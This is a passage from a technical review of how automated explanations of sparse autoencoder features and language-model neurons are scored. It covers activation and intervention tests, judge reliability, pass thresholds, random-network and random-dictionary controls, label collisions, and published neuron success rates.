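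An explanation that fails an activation test can still pass an intervention test. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on various prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks, but promotes "her", "she" and "herself". "Promotes female pronouns" is a good explanation of this feature, but it gives a judge little help in predicting where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores.

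Vague explanations are a problem here too. Liu and colleagues first scored an output explanation by the share of the ten most promoted tokens that it covered, and found that a broad explanation could cover them all. They then added a penalty for tokens that the intervention suppresses:

output score = (promotion covered − suppression covered) / total promotion

Suppose an intervention raises the scores of its most promoted tokens by 10 points in total. If an explanation covers tokens that account for 8 of those points, but also covers suppressed tokens that lost 3 points, its output score is 0.5, which is just enough to pass.

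The two kinds of test often support different descriptions of one feature, so passing an activation test doesn't establish what the feature does. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features with passing explanations for both input and output, and in 70.7% of cases the two explanations described different concepts. One feature, for example, fired on mentions of tourism but promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The exact share is uncertain, because two researchers who classified 40 such pairs agreed on only 70% of them.

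Intervention tests can also mislead, because forcing a feature to an unusually high value may produce effects that the feature doesn't have at ordinary levels. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by intervening in texts where the feature is already active and limiting how far they raise it.

### Which texts to test on

The same explanation can score very differently depending on the test texts. Suppose 10% of a feature's firings are strong, in the top half of its activation range, and the other 90% are weak. Its explanation fits 95% of the strong firings but only 30% of the weak ones.

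| How the researcher chooses firings to test | Share that the explanation fits |
|---|---|
| Strongest 10% only | 95% |
| Equal numbers from evenly spaced bands of activation | 62.5% |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the firings, ranked by strength | 36.5% |

The methods in the lower two rows both cover the whole activation range. Bricken and colleagues used evenly spaced activation bands, which give rare strong firings as much weight as common weak ones. Paulo and colleagues split the firings by strength into ten equal-sized groups, which gives every firing equal weight. Both choices are valid, but the success rates they produce aren't comparable.

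Tests on the strongest firings can also favour the wrong explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from top examples were more concise and specific but missed more of the weaker firings, while explanations written from the whole range were sometimes too broad. A test on top examples alone would not detect the missed firings.

Elhage and colleagues later became pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when someone is trying to make those activations clearer. Other concepts may remain in the network's weak activations, which the raters didn't examine. Their redesigned network may therefore look more interpretable partly because its design moves some concepts into weak activations. This undermines their comparison of the two networks as well as the absolute rates.

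Many simulation studies test explanations on a mix of top-activating and random texts, called top-and-random scoring. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their tests with only random fragments and found significantly lower scores, as OpenAI had for neurons. Part of the drop is real, because explanations written from the strongest firings often don't fit the rest. The small sample also contributes, because strong firings are rare and a few random fragments will probably contain none. The researchers expect this to make the correlation too low. With enough text, they consider random fragments the better test.

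On random fragments, features still consistently scored higher than the alternatives, such as single neurons, so the choice of texts changed the level of the scores more than it changed this comparison.

### False alarms on natural text

Test sets usually contain far more firings than ordinary text does. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000. A judge using the explanation predicts 90% of the firings and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other tokens. The balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 99%, or 94.5%. On a million tokens of natural text, the results would be:

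| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts a firing | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 predicted firings are real, so precision is 0.9%. In general:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. In a test set where the feature fires on half the tokens, the same judge would have a precision of 98.9%.

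Correlations depend on the mix in the same way. If we count each firing as 1 and everything else as 0, the correlation between predicted and actual firing is 0.89 on the half-and-half test set but 0.09 on natural text. This is another reason not to read top-and-random scores as measures of how well an explanation predicts activation on ordinary text.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half of the predicted firings to be real. Ordinary detection tests are far too small to confirm a rate that low. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would have an 82% chance of making no mistakes on 20 random negative examples. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 negative examples with no false alarms.

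The problem is less severe when the judge rates whole texts. If each text has 32 tokens and the feature rarely fires more than once in the same text, it fires in about 0.32% of texts. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be about 22%.

How much low precision matters depends on how the explanation is used. Predicting where a feature will fire requires high precision, but someone who already knows that the feature fired and wants to infer what the text probably contains depends mainly on recall.

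### Checking the judge

Human and model judges both make errors, so researchers need to measure those errors. In *C²R*, a paper on training sparse autoencoders, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge explanations written by a language model. Three people wrote and tested their own explanations for 30 features, with 15 test texts per feature. Their predictions about individual texts matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the features' final scores correlated at only 0.74 on average, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators.

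These figures are compatible. A mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 of each annotator's 450 predictions, and each mismatch changes a feature's score by a fifteenth, or about 0.067. The study's five types of autoencoder had average scores between 0.88 and 0.92, so most features probably had similar scores, and a few changed predictions could reorder them. The judge is therefore better suited to estimating an average over many features than to deciding whether a particular feature passes.

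Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of explanations at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Liu and colleagues had two of their own researchers rate 40 features without seeing the model judge's scores or each other's. They rated how plausibly each explanation connected the feature's input to its output. The two people agreed on 92.5% of pass decisions, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies that they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. The kappa describes agreement between the two people, not between people and the model. The model judge matched one person on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37.

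These are good results, but 40 features is a small sample, and the 95% interval for 38 of 40 is 83% to 99%. The researchers also chose the features to cover low, middle and high scores, so a random sample might contain more or fewer borderline cases.

A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also judged the explanations for the full set of 250 features. It agreed with the original judge on 80.4% of pass decisions about the input–output connection. But the original judge passed at least 80% of the explanations on this measure, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. The two models' scores for the connection had a moderate rank correlation of 0.65. For output scores, they agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

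### Correcting a rate for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the success rate. Sensitivity is the share of good explanations that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad explanations that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good explanations that pass correctly with bad ones that pass by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

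Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 35% of explanations. The estimated true share of good explanations is (0.35 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.7, or about 21%. In a sample of 1,000, about 214 explanations would be good, and 193 of those would pass. About 157 of the 786 bad ones would also pass, so about 45% of the 350 passes would be mistakes.

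The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. If the 35% came from 21 passes among 60 features, the interval before correction is 24% to 48%. After correction it is 6% to 39%, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity usually aren't known precisely. Suppose a researcher estimates the specificity, the share of bad explanations the judge fails, from 20 bad explanations, and the judge fails 16 of them. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. At 92%, the corrected success rate would be about 33%. At 58%, the judge would pass 42% of explanations even if all of them were bad. That is more than it actually passed, so the correction formula gives a negative rate. When most explanations fail, a handful of bad explanations is therefore too few to check a judge.

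Researchers should report separately how often a judge passes bad explanations and how often it fails good ones, because overall agreement with people isn't enough for the correction either. Suppose a person rates 20 explanations good and 20 bad, and the judge disagrees on 2 of the 40. An observed success rate of 35% would be corrected to 28% if the judge passed two bad explanations, and to 39% if it failed two good ones.

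The formula also treats the human verdicts as correct and assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new sample. The second assumption can fail when researchers compare two methods. If one method writes more fluent explanations and the judge is more lenient towards fluent ones, applying the same correction to both methods will leave a difference that still partly reflects the judge's leniency.

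### Where to set the pass mark

Most scores lie on a scale, so somebody has to choose the point at which an explanation passes. Liu and colleagues required an explanation to pass on input, output and the connection between them, and 80.0% of their 250 features did. They then moved one pass mark at a time and recalculated the rate from the same scores:

| Pass mark moved | Lower mark | Original mark | Higher mark |
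|---|---|---|---|
| Both input shares | 0.7: 80.0% | 0.8: 80.0% | 0.9: 49.6% |
| Output score | 0.4: 80.8% | 0.5: 80.0% | 0.6: 62.8% |
| Input–output connection, from 1 to 5 | 3: 80.0% | 4: 80.0% | 5: 16.4% |

Lowering a pass mark hardly changed the pass rate, but raising one reduced it sharply. This is probably because the system stopped revising an explanation once it passed all the original marks or the attempts ran out, so many scores ended up at or just above the marks. Before any revision, only 8.0% of the explanations passed.

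The revisions also probably make the final scores somewhat too high. The system kept the best of up to ten attempts, judged by the same scores that the researchers later reported, and some attempts will have scored well partly by luck. Scoring the finished explanations again on texts not used in the revisions would remove this bias.

A researcher who sets the pass mark before seeing any scores can't choose the mark that gives the most attractive success rate. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers apply a mark that suits their purpose. For example, someone using explanations to browse a dictionary can accept a lower mark than someone relying on one explanation to predict what a model will do.

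## Control tests: what the procedure scores when there is little to find

A success rate is hard to interpret without the same procedure's rate on a control, a case where it should find little. Suppose 60 of 100 features from a trained network get explanations that pass. If only 10 of 100 features from a network with random weights pass, training probably accounts for most of the successes. If 55 pass, the procedure rates most features as interpretable even in a network that has learned nothing. With only 100 features from each network, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

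Each control randomises a different part of the procedure, so each tests a different alternative explanation for a high score.

| Control | Random part | What a high score on the control would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The direction that stands in for a feature | Almost any direction in the network looks interpretable |
| Random or shuffled weights | The network | The patterns come from the text or the network's design, not from training |
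| Partly random dictionary | Some of the autoencoder's weights | An autoencoder can score well without finding directions that the network uses |
| Swapped explanations | Which explanation goes with which feature | The test hardly depends on what the explanation says |

### Random directions

In the first control, a researcher draws a random vector r, computes r·x for each activation vector x, and treats the result as the activation of a made-up feature. Cunningham and colleagues did this in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They also tested single entries of the activation vector and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They scored 150 units of each kind by simulation.

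The learned features scored far higher overall, but their advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers. Another possibility is that features in those layers are best explained by their effect on the output, which the explainer model wasn't shown.

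This control isn't perfectly matched, because random directions fire much more often than learned features. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero, but a random direction whose values are centred on zero would still be active on about half of all tokens. Part of the difference in scores may come from how rarely the learned features fire. A closer match would give each random direction a threshold that makes it fire about as rarely as a feature.

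### Networks with random or shuffled weights

An autoencoder learns from a network's activations, which depend on both the network and the text, so some features might reflect patterns in the text that would appear with any network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the weight values but changes their arrangement, so any difference between the two autoencoders' features must come from the arrangement.

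Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. The researchers inspected the features informally and knew which network they were looking at, but they published the features so that others could check.

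Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of this control with automated scoring. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers of each. Each model had five variants, which differed in their weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens).

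| Variant | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, as above | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

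They sampled 100 features at random from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then acted as the judge in a fuzzing test. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks an example with correctly highlighted tokens above one with incorrectly highlighted tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Among the randomly sampled features in the paper's appendix, four from the first layers of the trained network scored between 0.84 and 0.99, and four from the same layers of the noise control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The procedure can therefore give low scores, but it gave the randomised networks high ones because each token still had a consistent embedding,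 which left simple patterns to find.

Trained and random networks still scored similarly when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active features. But they report that random networks scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also say that automated scores separated trained from random networks in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model.

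### Why the scores match but the features differ

The features themselves differed more than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples that activate it most. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

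The paper shows nine randomly chosen features from the randomised versions of the largest model. In its top examples, each feature activates on a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". One feature from layer 20 activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have little in common except those letters.

Features that respond to a single token are easy to explain, because a judge who knows the token can recognise it almost every time. In the randomised networks, features that responded to more tokens tended to get lower scores. But the trained network had some features that responded to many tokens and still scored well, such as one from layer 20 that fires on parts of surnames and scored 0.90.

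The two studies can both be right because Bricken and colleagues set the single-token features aside and found little else they could interpret, whereas an automated score counts a single-token feature as a full success. Suppose 40% of a trained network's features are single-token features that score 0.95 on average, and the rest respond to context and score 0.80. Suppose also that 90% of a random network's features are single-token features that score 0.90, and the rest score 0.50. Both networks average 0.86, although only the trained one has interpretable features that respond to context.

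Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting success rates separately for features with low and high entropy. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. The features in the noise control had high entropy because they fired on an arbitrary mixture of tokens, so high entropy suggests abstractness only when the score is also high.

The studies also used different parts of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained on the activations of an MLP layer, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the token's embedding remains part of the total even if every layer is random. This probably makes single-token features easier to find there.

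Heap and colleagues suggest a more general reason why random networks keep some structure. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one concept. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, a random two-layer network seemed to preserve sparse structure and perhaps increase it, but the researchers don't claim to know which effect explains their results on transformers.

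They conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that the features reflect learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. Tests of a feature's effect on the output are less prone to this problem. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the autoencoder gets no information about how later parts of the network use the activations. If a feature's effect on the output matches its explanation, that match can't come from the text alone.

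### Dictionaries with random parts

Instead of randomising the network, a researcher can randomise part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

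- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts random and can move only a limited distance, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. To measure interpretability, they drew 200 live features at random from each dictionary they tested. GPT-4o-mini explained each feature from up to 15 of its top examples, then used the explanation to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't.

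With BatchTopK, a common autoencoder design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Each figure comes from a single training run. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 across features, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.02, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.04.

This result is weaker evidence against the interpretability score than it first appears. The test measures how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen autoencoder has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The paper doesn't give the same percentage for the fully trained dictionary, but it must be at least two thirds, because if more than a third of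 the features had scored 0.7 or below, the average would be under the reported 0.90 even if all the others were perfect. Still, a 30% success rate for features with random firing patterns is high enough that studies using this test should report it.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests, because they can partly align with the network's true features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that they can't align, having calculated that an arbitrary direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong resemblance. Letting the directions move raised the share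 of variance that the dictionary explained from 0.43, with the same kind of random directions fully frozen, to 0.79.

The researchers compared the dictionaries on three further measures, shown here for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma. Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

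| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines comes close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across all models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Because each autoencoder had only three training runs, the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines perform as well as the trained autoencoder.

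According to the researchers, the random dictionaries reach high probing accuracy because some of their tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. We therefore learn little about a randomly chosen feature from a probing test that selects the best one.

Directions that look random may partly reflect short training. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that reconstruction was already good after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* also reports that reconstruction converges while dictionaries still look random. With much longer training, however, the similarity between dictionaries on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the level expected of random ones.

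*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used dictionaries with random decoders as a control on image models. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well than trained ones and used more active features. A random-decoder control can differ from the trained dictionary in more than its directions, so researchers should report how many features are active in each.

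Real networks have no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses artificial data. Its controls include dictionaries with random weights and a perfect dictionary made from the true directions and their exact activations. A useful score should be low for the random dictionaries and high for the perfect one.

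Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each measure separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that random dictionaries and random networks test for different sources of apparent interpretability, so a method that passes one control still needs the other.

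### Explanations swapped between features

The easiest control to run needs no new training. The researcher gives the judge each feature's test texts with another feature's explanation. If the score stays high, the judge must be using something other than the explanation, such as a clue in how the researcher chose the texts. The random explanations in Molinari and colleagues' study of company descriptions were a control of this kind, and they gave much lower accuracy than the correct ones.

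The result of swapping explanations between features depends on how similar the features are. An explanation of a base64 feature will be useless for a feature that fires on legal terms, so a random swap is an easy test to pass. A swap between similar features is a harder test. Suppose an explanation scores 0.90 on its own feature, 0.52 on a random one and 0.89 on a similar one. The explanation contains information, but only about what the two similar features have in common.

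### One explanation for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision, where several features share an explanation that may be accurate for all of them. He measured it in 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

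McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature, in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so identifying one of N features takes log₂N bits. If nₐ features share label a, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂nₐ bits to find the right one. Averaged over all features, the information that the labels provide is:

I = log₂N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂nₐ

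For the 722 features, full identification takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 of these, or 70%, and leave 2.85.

Someone who read a label and guessed among the features that share it would be right 235 times out of 722, or 33%, so the 70% is not how often a label identifies the right feature. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely features.

Ordinary scores miss the information lost when features share a label. Suppose a dictionary has eight features. Four fire on plural nouns, but each in a different kind of text: algebra, biology, court rulings or recipes. All four are labeled "plural nouns". Two others share the label "legal terms", and the last two have labels of their own. Identifying one of the eight features takes 3 bits. Knowing its label still leaves (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.25 bits on average, so the labels provide 1.75 of the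 3 bits, or 58%.

Suppose a judge takes the fuzzing test for the algebra feature, using the label "plural nouns". It accepts all 50 correctly highlighted nouns and rejects 19 of the 20 wrongly highlighted tokens. It accepts the other one because that token happens to be a plural noun. Its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. The other three features could get the same score, and swapping labels among the four would not change their scores.

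Detection scoring has the same weakness, because with random texts as negative examples the judge rarely has to separate the feature from a similar one. McCann proves this for a narrow case, in which two features with the same explanation must get the same detection score if they fire on exactly the same test texts. Real features rarely overlap so completely, but the weakness doesn't depend on complete overlap. The surname feature in Heap and colleagues' appendix may be an example. All five of its printed examples concern actresses, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, but its explanation mentions only parts of surnames and scored 0.90.

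McCann proposes two corrections. One, collision-adjusted detection, divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its label. This takes almost no extra computation, but it is crude. Adding a meaningless word to a label would make it unique and remove the penalty, and differently worded labels with the same meaning are not penalized.

Discrimination scoring tests the explanation against the features most likely to be confused with it:

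1. Find the k features whose activations overlap most with those of the target.
2. For each of these, collect m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates only the target and the other activates only the similar feature.
3. Ask the judge how likely the target is to fire on each text, given its explanation.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates the target.

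With k = 8 and m = 4, the judge compares 32 pairs for each feature. An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5 if ties count as half a success. McCann's formula as written counts ties as failures, which would lower the score.

If the labels in the eight-feature example were more specific, such as "plural nouns in algebra", and the judge could then order 95% of the pairs correctly, the results would change as follows. The adjusted column gives the fuzzing score after McCann's division.

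| Labels of the four features | Fuzzing score | Adjusted score | Discrimination score | Identity resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "plural nouns" | 0.975 | 0.24 | About 0.5 | 58% |
| One for each kind of text | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 92% |

McCann didn't run either correction with a model judge, so we don't know how well explanations of real features would score. The 70% is also not an estimate for randomly chosen features. Many of the labelled features concern grammatical number, probably because Marks and colleagues were studying subject–verb agreement, and a sample concentrated on one topic will have more shared labels. Labels collided more in Gemma, where they resolved 62% of identity, than in Pythia, where they resolved 81%, and McCann attributes much of this difference to the same kind of concentration.

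Matching labels word for word misses near-duplicates such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases), which makes collisions look rarer than they are. Pooling features from different layers makes collisions look more common, because someone who already knows the layer only has to tell apart the features within it. More than half of the repeated labels appeared in at least two layers. The labels also left out details from the annotators' notes, which describe some of the "plural nouns" features as specific to algebra or scientific text. Some collisions therefore come from writing three-word labels, and longer explanations could remove them.

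## Success rates for randomly chosen neurons

Neurons are the easiest population to sample from because the network's design fixes their number, whereas the number of features in a dictionary depends on its training. Published success rates for neurons still range from about 0.5% to 60%, largely because researchers have used very different criteria.

### A blinded audit of ordinary and redesigned networks

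Elhage and colleagues ran their audit in 2022 to test a change to the transformer. In an ordinary MLP layer, a neuron's activation depends only on that neuron's own input. The researchers replaced this rule with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax function turns this list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest entries. Multiplying x by these shares leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) roughly the same but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This weakens a concept spread over many neurons more than a concept carried by one, which should make the network more likely to represent concepts with their own neurons.

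With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations, restored nearly all of the lost performance.

The researchers trained ordinary and redesigned networks in five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They drew 60 neurons at random from each network, 600 in all, and shuffled them so that raters didn't know which network a neuron came from. Raters had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of a neuron's strongest firings.

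| Size | Ordinary network | Redesigned network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The four smaller sizes together give 240 neurons of each type. The 95% interval for the 25-point difference is about 16 to 34 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the difference is only about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The redesigned network's fall from 60% to 42% is harder to attribute to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. But that should also have lowered the rate for the ordinary network, which stayed at about a third.

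The strictest rater passed about 20% of ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%, so the redesign either tripled the success rate or raised it by half. The audit measured only whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance. Some neurons that passed would fail closer inspection, and others may have failed only because nobody found the simple rule they follow in time.

The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer network with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two parts of the redesign. Its success rate was about halfway between those of the other two networks, so the extra normalisation may account for part of the gain.

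*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more recent redesign that keeps only the most active neurons. For each of 100 randomly sampled neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the strongest firings and used it to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. The ordinary network must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

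Like the 2022 audit, this test reveals little about weak firings, because it drew activating texts in proportion to the strength of the activation.

### GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI explained and scored all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, so it didn't need to sample. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. In its summary, OpenAI says only that "over 1,000" scored at least 0.8, but Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 in the released data. The success rate is therefore about 0.55%, or one neuron in 180, rather than the one in 300 that a count of 1,000 would imply. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

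*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. These scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of variation that the simulated activations account for, which is 64% at a score of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.151.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) review the study in *Automated Interpretability* and report that scores were lower in deeper layers. Scores also fell sharply as the network being explained grew, and OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in early layers, but Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on early-layer neurons in ordinary transformers. Both findings can be true, because 1,000 neurons are a tiny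 share of the network and could be unusually simple.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and GPT-4's were worse than theirs, although the summary doesn't include the size of the gap. Some of the low scores are therefore due to the explainer rather than the neurons. The simulator also contributed to the low scores, since larger simulators predicted activations better but still fell short of human performance.

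Besides revised explanations and more capable explainers, training the explained network with a different activation function raised the scores, which fits the SoLU results. The largest gain came from changing the target. Instead of a neuron, the researchers started from a random direction in layer 10 and repeated two steps:

1. GPT-4 explained the direction, and the simulator predicted its activations from the explanation.
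2. The researchers adjusted the direction to increase the correlation between its real activations and those predictions.

The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored higher. But this procedure searches for directions that are easy to explain, so the result shows that such directions exist and gives no evidence about how much of the layer's activity they cover.

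Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked how much these scores depend on the explanations. For 400 of the neurons, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

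GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this rule. The result means a simulator could have outscored GPT-4 just by identifying which texts activate the neuron, without identifying which tokens do. The explanations still contain some information. When Chen had a different model, Jev, predict the activations, it averaged 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

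Human ratings are much more favourable. Lee and colleagues selected neurons whose original score was above 0.35 and had GPT-4 write new explanations for them in OpenAI's format. Five of the researchers rated such explanations for one neuron per layer, without knowing which of several prompt formats had produced each one, and gave them an average of 4.37 out of 5. But explanations written the same way for neurons selected by the same rule had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The raters judged each explanation against the activations shown in OpenAI's online viewer, and an explanation can fit those well without predicting the neuron's activation on new text.

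### Errors and causal effects among the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's highest scores identified reliable explanations. They drew 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, and tested each explanation as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them.
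2. The researchers searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired. GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation.

They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% to be valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, so the neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that fitted its explanation. Recall was 0.50, so the explanation missed half of the firings. GPT-4 described one neuron as firing on days of the week, but it fired on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

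The explanations have an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56, compared with zero when they are paired with random neurons. Huang and colleagues still consider them too unreliable for practical decisions. The test is strict in that any activation above zero counts as a firing.

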